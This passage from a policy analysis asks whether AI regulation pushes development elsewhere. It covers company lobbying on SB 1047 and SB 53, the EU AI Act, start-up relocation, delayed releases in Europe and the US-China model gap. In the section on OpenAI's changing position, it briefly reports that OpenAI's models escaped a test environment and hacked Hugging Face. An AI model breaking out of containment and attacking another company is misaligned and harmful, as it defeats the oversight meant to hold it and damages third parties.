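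If California passes a law as demanding as SB 1047, researchers will have a better test. They could start now by recording how many technical staff each covered developer has in California and how much of its training its California teams run. Meta and Google are publicly traded, so researchers could also check whether they gave investors the same warning about SB 1047 that they gave lawmakers.

### OpenAI's changing position

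OpenAI has changed its message on regulation more than once. Axios (2025) reported in March that leading AI companies, which had once begged for regulation and warned of dangers, were now talking about the policies they needed to grow and beat China. Trump had just returned to office, and the new message suited his government. But the Chinese company DeepSeek had also released a surprisingly strong model that January, which gave the companies a real reason to worry more about Chinese competition.

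By June 2026, OpenAI's public policy agenda included support for SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois (OpenAI, 2026). The company also wanted Congress to pass a federal law that would eventually override state laws on the same risks.

That summer, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or being tested (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

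Constantin and 김 (2026) both describe SB 53 as a law that OpenAI once opposed. In *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?*, on the Korean site iNews24, 김 cites Lehane's 2025 letter and attributes OpenAI's change of position to the hack. But the letter did not name SB 53, and Lehane had asked for an easier way to comply with state rules, not for California to abandon them. OpenAI had also announced its support before it disclosed the hack. According to Mission Local, the company had noticed irregular activity by its AI agents in May, though nothing shows that this influenced the June agenda.

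On 9 September, Lehane (2026) endorsed four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. They concerned independent safety assessments, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. All four had already passed the legislature, so his support could no longer shape them and could only influence whether Newsom signed them. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. The same month, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI backed a measure to require independent audits, and SB 1047 had also required audits.

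Lehane's explanation is believable. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, and the case for monitoring models during training was much stronger than in 2024. But OpenAI's interests had also changed. California's attorney general was investigating the hack, and the company needed to repair its reputation. Lehane also hoped that similar state laws would become a national baseline for Congress to adopt, which would suit a company that prefers one federal standard. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given a large sum to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns for such a standard to replace differing state rules.

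Either new evidence or new interests would have led OpenAI to support these bills, so we can't tell from its support which one did. Its motives would be clearer if it backed a rule that cost it much more than it cost its competitors, or kept defending strong state laws after Congress had passed a weak federal one.

OpenAI now supports stronger state rules, a year after warning that such rules could help China. These positions may be consistent, because a company can expect a rule to push some development elsewhere and still think the rule worthwhile. Lehane still wanted a federal framework that avoided "driving innovation overseas", but he again gave no estimate of how much development would leave. Anyone who relied on OpenAI's 2025 warning should at least ask whether the company still believes it applies to the same kinds of rules.

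### Companies that want regulation

Companies that support regulation may also be acting out of self-interest. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. An established company might welcome a rule that harms its rivals more than itself. If compliance costs every company $10 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue but 10 percent for one with $100 million.

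Companies can influence how officials write rules. *Comments that Count* examined letters that public companies sent to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about proposed corporate governance rules. Most of the letters favoured managers, and the commission was more likely to cite companies' letters in its final rules. The study concludes that companies influenced the rules in managers' favour at shareholders' expense. AI companies have similar opportunities, and Lancieri expects some to try to capture AI regulation.

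Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if lawmakers amended it, and it backed SB 53. One amendment it wanted would have removed a proposed state body that would review developers' safety certifications. Anthropic spends money on safety and advertises this, so a law that makes competitors spend on safety too would reduce its cost disadvantage. It could also gain from chip export controls that hold back Chinese competitors, just as Nvidia could gain from looser controls that let it sell more chips.

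SB 53, however, would be a poor way to hurt start-ups, since most of its duties start at $500 million in revenue. OpenAI also says that frontier safety rules should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories". Such a law could still burden a growing competitor just as it became a serious threat, or burden one large company more than another. To see whether that had happened, one would compare each company's compliance costs with its revenue and check which provisions it had asked for.

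Anthropic does fairly well on the first of the six tests. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that when the company prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This broadly matches its public statements. But companies have a reason to list every conceivable risk in filings for investors, because investors may sue over any they omit. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing.

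He also read it as ruling out most of the slowdown discussed in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement Anthropic had endorsed, unless the rest of the industry joined in. The company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not succeed in using AI to improve AI. A company might take this position because it sincerely believed that only a coordinated slowdown would work, or because it wanted credit for supporting a slowdown it did not expect to happen.

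### Speakers with less to gain

Someone with no money at stake should be easier to trust, but such a person can be hard to find. For example, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser is a professor at MIT and a winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, but she also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

After AI companies told the US government about discoveries affecting some of the encryption systems in use, Goldwasser (2026) responded with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She argued for careful disclosure of dangerous findings but against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

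Goldwasser's company, Duality, sells homomorphic encryption, which lets people analyse data while it stays encrypted. The company may benefit if customers decide they need more cryptography, but it doesn't obviously benefit from more research into breaking it. Most homomorphic encryption depends on mathematical problems about lattices, and Anthropic had just published AI-assisted findings about possible weaknesses in some lattice-based encryption. A company in that business might well prefer that fewer people look for flaws. Goldwasser's stake is a reason to check her argument, but it doesn't explain why she made it.

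Her argument is also closer to saying that a slowdown would be futile than that it would push development elsewhere. If foreign researchers would find a weakness at the same time whether or not American laboratories slowed down, a slowdown would displace nothing and still fail to keep the weakness secret. Testing her argument requires knowing how much longer those researchers would take without the most capable American models. A two-week delay would be too short to replace vulnerable systems, but two years might be enough.

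People who admit something that weakens their own case can be more credible than people who seem neutral. Wiener, who wants stricter rules for American developers and is running for Congress, told Mission Local that "countless" open-source models were already free to download and that many came from overseas. This doesn't help his case for regulation, so he probably believes it. But he did not say that any rule had caused foreign developers to make those models.

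### When a self-interested warning is true

A rule may still cause displacement even if a company's warning about it is discredited. In the first example in this section, an official who decides that the company's threat is worthless as evidence should return to the original estimate of 20 percent, not to zero. Even proof that one company is bluffing is little evidence about companies that never spoke, or about users who might download a foreign model. A sincere warning can also be wrong, because a company's managers may intend to leave and then discover that their best researchers won't go with them.

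The oil companies that Coleman studied warned about the cost of a renewable fuel requirement while reassuring their shareholders, which made the warnings look insincere. But Morgenstern's review found that the requirement's costs at times far exceeded the EPA's estimate. An official who had ignored the warnings because of what the companies told shareholders would have made a serious mistake.

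## Testing whether AI companies and users leave regulated markets

The European Union is a good place to test whether AI companies leave because of regulation. It has a broad AI law, the AI Act, and strict data protection rules, and European founders have warned for years that they may leave. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The duties it places on providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, took effect a year later, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, until at least December 2027. Most of the evidence therefore shows how companies responded to a law they were expecting, or to older laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

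### Founders who may leave and founders who left

Between February and June 2026, DutchBasecamp, which supports start-ups, surveyed 155 European tech founders and senior staff. According to CCIA's *79% of Tech Founders Hit by Regulatory Friction* (2026), 24 percent had moved their headquarters or were considering it, primarily because of regulation. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, helped to launch the study.

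Domnick, Compano and colleagues (2026), in *New evidence on startup relocation*, counted actual moves for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. They estimated that 3.3 to 4.3 percent of European start-ups backed by venture capital relocated, as did 0.3 to 0.5 percent of comparable start-ups without it. The data covered almost 17,000 venture-backed companies, and the 3.3 percent figure is for confirmed moves, according to Science|Business.

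The survey and the count are compatible, because the 24 percent includes people who are only thinking about moving. If the respondents had moved at the JRC's higher rate, about 7 of the 155 would have left and another 30 would be considering a move. The JRC counted moves made for any reason, whereas the survey asked about regulation. Salter points out in *Three Big Ideas #58* that nearly half of the companies that moved did so within their first three years, so the JRC's rate seems to be the share that have ever moved, not the share that move each year.

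The survey respondents were not typical either. DutchBasecamp found them through its own network, partner organisations and open participation, and founders who are angry about regulation have more reason than others to answer questions about it. CCIA acknowledges that the results are not an estimate for all European start-ups. But the JRC's figures cover only the past, so they can't rule out a wave of departures among founders who were still undecided in 2026.

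A comparison group makes this kind of survey more informative. *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey by The App Association, another trade group. Nearly 60 percent of small European tech companies said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 percent of small American ones. The difference is about 16 percentage points, so someone who saw only the European figure would probably overestimate the effect of Europe's rules.

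The most successful companies leave more often. An earlier study of 11,000 venture-backed start-ups in 17 European countries found that 6 percent had relocated, but these accounted for 17 percent of the value all the start-ups had created, according to TUM's *Venture Capital and the International Relocation of Startups*. Nearly 30 percent of European start-ups that came to be worth more than $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021. A low average rate is therefore only weak evidence that frontier AI companies will stay. Europe has very few companies that could build a frontier model, and losing one would hardly change the average.

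Regulation is unlikely to be the main reason for the moves in the JRC's data. Start-ups with venture capital move about ten times as often as those without it, though both face the same European laws. American investors often want a company to have an American parent before they invest. Venture capitalists also choose ambitious companies, which might have moved anyway. The rate also varies by country, from 1.9 percent in Italy and Spain to 14.9 percent in Romania. EU-wide laws such as the GDPR apply in all three, so they can't explain much of that difference, though they could still raise the rate a little everywhere.

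### Headquarters move and engineers stay

The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) draws on 71 interviews with founders and executives, most of them in digital technology. Of their companies, 55 had moved to the United States, 13 to the United Kingdom and 3 elsewhere. The interviewees most often cited access to customers and funding as the reason. In 11 cases, investors had explicitly asked for the move, and other founders moved because they expected investors to ask.

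Founders also often complained about regulation, though much of it had nothing to do with AI. They objected to monthly tax filings in Germany, compulsory visits to notaries, and labour laws that make it slow and expensive to dismiss staff. Some said the GDPR was disproportionately costly for small companies, or that the AI Act slowed experiments at a stage when they needed to move quickly. Several of these burdens come from national law, so repealing the AI Act would not remove them.

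None of the 71 companies had moved completely. Typically, a company did a "flip", in which the founders set up a parent company, often in Delaware, and made the European company its subsidiary. The founders hired salespeople in America, and one or more of them moved there for a while to meet investors and customers. Research and engineering stayed in the EU, where the founders considered technical staff skilled and relatively cheap. In some cases the American company was little more than a shell for the benefit of investors and clients.

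The bank picked companies that had moved or were considering it, so its interviews cannot show how many founders had the same complaints but stayed. But complete moves are also rare in the JRC's much larger dataset. Of the venture-backed companies that relocated, 97 percent kept some operations at home. For 17,000 start-ups, these rates imply about 560 to 730 moves, only about 17 to 22 of them complete.

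A company that moves only its legal address and sales team has not displaced any AI development, though the development could follow later. Salter cites research on relocated companies that eventually went public, which found that about 65 percent of their workforce ended up in the new country. Some of those jobs may never have existed without American money, so Europe did not necessarily lose all of them.

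### Two studies of the AI Act that seem to disagree

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, tested whether inventors in the EU had patented less after major new rules. For the AI Act, they counted about 102,000 applications to the European Patent Office for neural networks, machine learning and similar techniques, and compared the yearly average for 2016–2020 with the figure for 2021. Applications grew by 97.9 percent from the EU, 78.6 percent from the United States and 102.3 percent from the rest of the world. They also counted only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three countries, which they treat as a sign of quality. Those grew by 126.7 percent in the EU and 104.9 percent in the United States.

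These results rule out a collapse in European AI patents in 2021, but they show little about the AI Act's effect. The Commission published its proposal in late April 2021, when almost a third of the only year counted as "after" the proposal had passed. Research also usually begins long before a patent application is filed, so many of the 2021 applications must have come from projects started before anyone knew what the Act would require.

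Tomić and Dragičević also used synthetic control, comparing the EU with a weighted average of other countries that was roughly half the United States and the rest Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. The EU's result for AI patents was 3.8 percentage points higher than this average. To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the analysis for each of eleven other countries as if it had adopted the Act. The EU ranked seventh out of twelve, with a p-value of 0.58, so the gap is well within what chance would produce.

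They interpret the AI results as the combined effect of regulation and subsidies, because EU spending on AI rose at the same time as regulation and they could not separate their effects. One of the programmes they mention is the €43 billion Chips Act, but the EU did not adopt it until 2023, so it can hardly have produced patents filed in 2021.

The data on inventors do not rule out a brain drain from Europe, because they count anyone living in the United States as American. In 2022, about 98 AI patents had American inventors and European owners, while about 77 had European inventors and American owners. This comparison misses a French researcher who moves to California and patents something there for Google, because both the inventor and the owner count as American. The trend is also less favourable to Europe than the totals, because the gap between the two flows shrank from 47 patents in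 2018 to 22 in 2022.

They attribute only 1.7 percent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to regulation, with a confidence interval from −4.0 to 9.7 percent, but this estimate does not settle the matter either. They measured regulation with a general index of product market rules, which is a poor guide to the burden of a specific law on AI or personal data.

A student thesis completed in December 2025, by contrast, found that the number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell significantly relative to the number in the United States after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The thesis used a difference-in-differences analysis of more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023 and listed in Crunchbase, a commercial database. The result held in several robustness checks. The same analysis found only a slight, temporary effect when the GDPR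 began to apply in 2018.

The thesis covers more of the period after the proposal than the patent study does, but other events in those years could also have affected its results. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and European energy prices soared. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, setting off an investment boom centred on California. If American founders responded faster than European ones, the EU would have fallen behind in new start-ups even without the Act. Parallel trends before 2021 would not rule this out. Crunchbase may also list new American companies sooner than European ones, which would make the latest European figures too low.

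Both studies could be right about what they counted. Fixed compliance costs are a greater burden on small companies, so fewer people could start companies while the number of patents keeps growing, because established companies file many patents and a start-up may have none. This explanation is speculative until someone applies the same method to both outcomes over the same years.

A third study, *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026), examined six years of data on approvals and patents for medical devices that use AI, and on investment in AI health start-ups. It found no sustained, statistically significant change after the Commission announced the Act, although one data source showed a difference in averages between EU and non-EU countries. Medical devices already needed approval under other European laws, so the AI Act probably changed less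 for their makers than for other software companies.

The choice of end date can also decide the result. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) tracks a published index of AI hiring. The index's median across 27 countries was positive from 2018 to 2020, negative from 2021 to 2023, and then rose to 6.80 in 2024 and 7.96 in 2025. A critic of the EU AI Act could stop in 2023 and report three negative years right after the proposal, while a supporter could point out that the two best years followed its adoption. Neither comparison would show that the Act caused the changes in hiring.

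### Why fewer start-ups does not mean displacement

Suppose that the AI Act prevented 200 start-ups from forming in the EU, and that 20 of the founders started the same company in the United States, 60 took jobs at existing European companies and 120 did something unrelated to AI. The displacement rate, measured in start-ups, would be 20/200, or 0.1. If all 200 had founded their companies in the United States, it would be 1. The thesis found a relative decline in European start-ups, which is consistent with either case. It could not track the would-be founders because they are not in the database.

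Founders' choice of legal address is another problem, because it can make the relative decline look larger when no development has moved. The European Investment Bank also interviewed founders from the EU who had set up an American company from the start and later opened a European subsidiary for their engineers. A database can count such a company as American rather than European, even though its developers never left Warsaw or Tallinn.

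Companies also abandon AI projects for reasons other than the law. *To Build or Not to Build?* sorts the reasons for abandoning projects into six groups. Legal concerns are one, and the others include lack of money, technical difficulties and opposition from staff or customers. Abandoning a project can be a good outcome if the system would not have worked or would have harmed people. A fall in start-ups might therefore be an economic loss, a safety benefit or both.

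A better study could compare AI start-ups within the EU. The Act puts heavy duties on high-risk AI, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring, and very light ones on AI for uses such as video games. If the Act is discouraging founders, the number of hiring start-ups should fall relative to games start-ups in the EU but not in the United States. An AI boom centred on California would affect both kinds of company, so it would distort this comparison less. Because lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties, researchers still have a year to record where the affected companies' engineers work and where they train their models. They would also need to trace founders, perhaps through their professional profiles, to see whether those who didn't start a company in Europe started one abroad.

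### Why moving does not escape the Act

The AI Act regulates access to the EU market, so it still binds a company that moves abroad but keeps its European customers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* notes that a foreign provider of a high-risk system or a general-purpose model may have the extra duty of appointing a representative established in the EU. Importers and distributors also have duties, so a foreign company cannot avoid the Act simply by selling through a European partner.

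The AI Act also largely exempts research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. A company therefore has little to gain by moving its laboratory, the part of the business that matters most for displacement. This fits the European Investment Bank's finding that research stayed behind, but founders' satisfaction with European engineers explains the finding at least as well.

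A start-up that planned to sell only to Americans would lose little revenue by giving up European customers to escape the Act, but it would have had few duties under the Act even if it had stayed in Europe. A company like OpenAI or Google would lose a great deal of revenue. In the inequality used earlier to predict displacement, r is the share of compliance costs that a company avoids by moving. It is close to zero for any company that keeps selling in Europe.

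Difficulty enforcing the Act could still weaken this reasoning. A small developer with no European staff or bank account may ignore the Act, as some foreign websites ignore American age-check laws. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there is hardly any record yet of how it treats foreign companies that don't comply.

### Products that arrive late

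Large AI companies have mostly stayed in Europe but released some products there late or not at all. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. In the EU, 11 percent were unavailable or arrived later than in the United States, compared with 7 percent in the UK. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26 percent in the EU.

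GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. The main legal obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data. The attributions rest on public sources, which often include the companies' own explanations, and a company whose product isn't ready may prefer to blame EU regulation.

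The UK has broadly the same data protection law as the EU but had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. If so, the EU could reduce delays by giving clearer guidance, without weakening data protection.

Several products that critics cited as missing from regulated markets have since become available there. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) complained that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was unavailable in the EU and the UK, and also listed Meta's AI assistant. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, cited ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode.

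| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features |
| Claude 3 Opus, web version | March 2024 | May 2024 |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode | September 2024 | October 2024 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 |
| Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Announced June 2026 for later that year | No date given |

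The delays ranged from a few weeks to a year and a half. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the most capable model available, although European developers could build on the model from the first day. Delays have become rarer, and none of the models publicly released in the first five months of 2026 reached the EU or the UK late. GovAI suggests that American national security restrictions may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation is.

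Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) describes a more recent exception. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest technology platforms to open up to competitors, and Apple said regulators had rejected all its proposals for doing so safely. One proposal was to launch Siri AI immediately and give rival assistants similar access gradually over 18 months, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*.

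Apple's warning has unusually good evidence behind it. The company planned to withhold Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU but release it there on Macs. The Commission has placed the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA's strictest duties, but not the Mac's. This suggests that the DMA is the obstacle, since the AI Act or the GDPR should have been a problem for the Mac version too. Apple also gives up more by withholding a major feature from millions of iPhone owners than by only threatening to. But Apple would benefit if the delay persuaded regulators to let it keep competitors out, so the delay could be a lobbying tactic as well as a response to a real legal difficulty.

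A withheld product is a loss to Europeans who would have used it, but it isn't displacement by itself. OpenAI built Sora whether or not Germans could use it, so the delay didn't move any development. The delay could have displaced users if Europeans had turned to a less careful company's video generator while they waited, but nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

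In the best-studied case of users losing access to a chatbot, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 31 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after making changes to satisfy the authority.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban using hourly data on more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Because the ban came suddenly and only in Italy, they could use difference-in-differences to compare Italian programmers with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered.

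Kreitmeir and Raschky also used synthetic control on daily data for Google searches and for Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Both datasets showed a significant rise in Italians' interest in tools for getting around the block. The researchers concluded that users had adapted quickly, after a short disruption to their work.

That is evidence of evasion, but little evidence that users moved to a more dangerous product. An Italian who used a VPN to reach ChatGPT was using the same model from the same company. The ban no longer protected that person's data, but it did not send them to an unregulated developer. Some of the recovery may have come from programmers returning to their old ways of working. A rise in searches for VPNs, as with the American age checks on pornography, may partly reflect curiosity about the news.

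The effect on output is also less certain than it appears from the 50 percent figure. In a later version of the research, which used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. If losing ChatGPT made some people more productive, they had little reason to look for a replacement.

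Italians also had fewer alternatives to ChatGPT in 2023. Open-weight models were much weaker and harder to install, so a VPN was the obvious workaround. Someone who loses access to a chatbot today can choose among many capable models, including free ones that run on a home computer. The Italian results may therefore overstate how many people would now return to the original service and understate how many would switch to another.

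### Missing data on users

There appears to be no comparable study of what users did after a chatbot ban or age limit in 2025 or 2026, although such restrictions were not rare. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose model anyone could still download. That November, Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with them. The company chose to do this while facing lawsuits and political pressure, but researchers could study the effects much as they would study those of a legal age limit.

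An age limit allows a natural comparison between 17- and 18-year-olds, who are much alike, because it applies only to the younger group. Researchers could ask both groups which chatbots they use before and after the limit takes effect, and check the answers against app records that some of them agree to share. If the limit cut use of restricted chatbots by 50 hours a week per hundred 17-year-olds, relative to the 18-year-olds, and their use of unrestricted ones rose by 10 hours, the displacement rate would be 0.2. The survey would also have to count teenagers who lied about their age to keep using restricted chatbots, since they evaded the limit without moving to another supplier.

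Open-weight models are harder to study. Download counts include automated downloads and repeat downloads by the same person, and they miss copies passed on through other sites. They also don't measure how much people use a model after downloading it. A download that is never used counts the same as one that a company uses to serve a thousand customers.

A researcher could partly measure whether users switch by studying companies that rent out access to open-weight models over the internet. Their records show roughly where customers are and how much they use each model. If one country banned a popular chatbot and its neighbours did not, a jump in that country's use of less restricted models would be fairly good evidence of switching. These records would miss people who run a model on their own computers, who may include those with the most to hide. The best available way to study them is probably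 to recruit regular users before a restriction begins and ask the same people, anonymously, what they use afterwards.

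## Testing whether rival countries fill the gap

Many of the open-weight models that users could switch to are Chinese. The claim with the highest stakes is that China will take the lead if the United States slows frontier AI. That depends on how far behind Chinese developers are, how much of their progress relies on American chips and models, and whether they would speed up because American developers had slowed down. The size of the gap, which public debate concentrates on, isn't enough to show whether an American rule would cause displacement.

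### How far behind Chinese developers are

Researchers usually measure the gap in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each open-weight model's release and the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind because another 29 days had passed, so the same model can be described as either two or three months behind.

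The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. An American company that wants to run a strong model on its own servers already has a reason to choose a Chinese one, so downloads of Chinese models in the United States would not prove that a rule had caused them.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. Stanford University's annual AI Index had already put it at 2.7 percent in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The gap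 didn't necessarily widen between April and June, since Stanford and Bloomberg Intelligence may have compared different models on different tests.

The percentage gap between two models' scores is also a poor measure of how many months separate them. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8 percent below the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, and was three months behind. Ergo scored 12 percent below the leading model and was six months behind.

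Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capabilities index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Up to late 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch AI also found that in 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. These figures measure different gaps, because some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American.

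These estimates are less precise than they look. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But the margin of error for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148.4 to 159.3. If its true score was 150, it had only matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was more than eight months old. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models every few months, so the follower rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. The measured gap therefore depends on whether the follower is compared with the next model above it or below it. Scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve to each country's scores and measure the distance between the curves.

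Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fitted curves of that kind to data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could. The length had been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so the gap in months was

5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4

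For open models, it had been doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

Such extrapolations have a poor but short record. In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, who founded an AI company, fitted a line to the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. He doubted the result even then, and *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) repeats the analysis for 18 separate tests, across which the average gap had stayed just under five months the whole time. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index, also from Artificial Analysis.

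For a safety rule, the gap in dangerous abilities matters more than the gap in general ones. The British government's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a gap at the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range for a later Chinese model.

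The British institute and its American counterpart also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. One test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives a model a known software flaw and checks whether it can build a complete attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Moonshot had claimed that the model's general performance was close to that of the best American models.

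| Estimate | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, task length | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| AI Security Institute | Chinese open-weight and closed models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
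| Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 2026 | 6–7 months |

All of these comparisons cover only models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a rule delayed only the release of American models, the gap between public models would shrink even if American laboratories kept their lead in private ones.

### What a six-month pause would do

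Suppose that a Chinese follower is 8 months behind and the American leader pauses for 6 months. If the follower makes its progress independently, it closes the gap to 2 months. If it loses half its pace without a leader to learn from, it advances by only 3 months' worth of progress, and the gap closes to 5. In general,

gap after the pause = G − (1 − d)T

where G is the gap beforehand, T is the length of the pause and d is the share of its pace that the follower loses. If the follower speeds up instead, d is negative.

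| Gap before a 6-month pause | Follower speeds up by 25% | Follower keeps its pace | Follower loses half its pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Follower leads by 4.5 | Follower leads by 3 | Level |
| 4 months | Follower leads by 3.5 | Follower leads by 2 | 1 month behind |
| 8 months | 0.5 months behind | 2 months behind | 5 months behind |

People who disagree about a pause may be disagreeing about the size of the starting gap. With the 3-month gap that Raschka measured, an independent follower would take the lead after 3 months, halfway through the pause. With an 8-month gap, an independent follower would need an 8-month pause to draw level, and one that slowed to half its pace would need 16 months.

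A follower can catch up with the leader without any displacement. If the leader gives up 6 months of progress during a pause and the follower keeps its usual pace, the gap shrinks by 6 months, but the displacement rate is 0 because the follower does nothing extra in response. If the follower speeds up by 25 percent, it gains an extra 1.5 months of progress, and the rate is 0.25. If it slows to half its usual pace, the rate is −0.5, and the pause reduces development in both countries.

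The value of d would probably change during the pause. A follower 8 months behind could keep learning from models the leader had already released, and the lack of new ones might not slow it until it had nearly caught up. If it kept its full pace for four months and then slowed to half pace for the other two, it would make 5 months of progress and end 3 months behind.

To estimate d, researchers would need to know how much Chinese developers' progress slowed when they lost access to American models and, separately, to American chips. They would need each laboratory's release dates and test scores from before and after each loss, and the shares of its training data and compute that came from American sources. Because some laboratories depend more on American models or chips than others, researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare the more dependent ones with the rest.

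### Dependence on American models and computing

Some of that evidence began to appear in November 2026. American laboratories had made their models harder to distil, and on 19 November a US rule began requiring data centres abroad to get a licence before supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Reuters interviewed people familiar with two leading Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and Z.ai, for a story that The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

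Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not. One person blamed the safeguards against distillation for part of the delay and said the computing rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. People at Moonshot expected the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing.

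Taken literally, Moonshot's forecast means that the company would lose at least half its pace, as in the illustration. But the forecast is about losing computing power, which an American pause would not cause by itself. Moonshot could keep renting chips during a pause, perhaps at lower prices, because American laboratories that had paused training would need fewer. Release intervals are also a rough measure of pace, since a model that takes a year to build may be a bigger improvement than one that takes six months.

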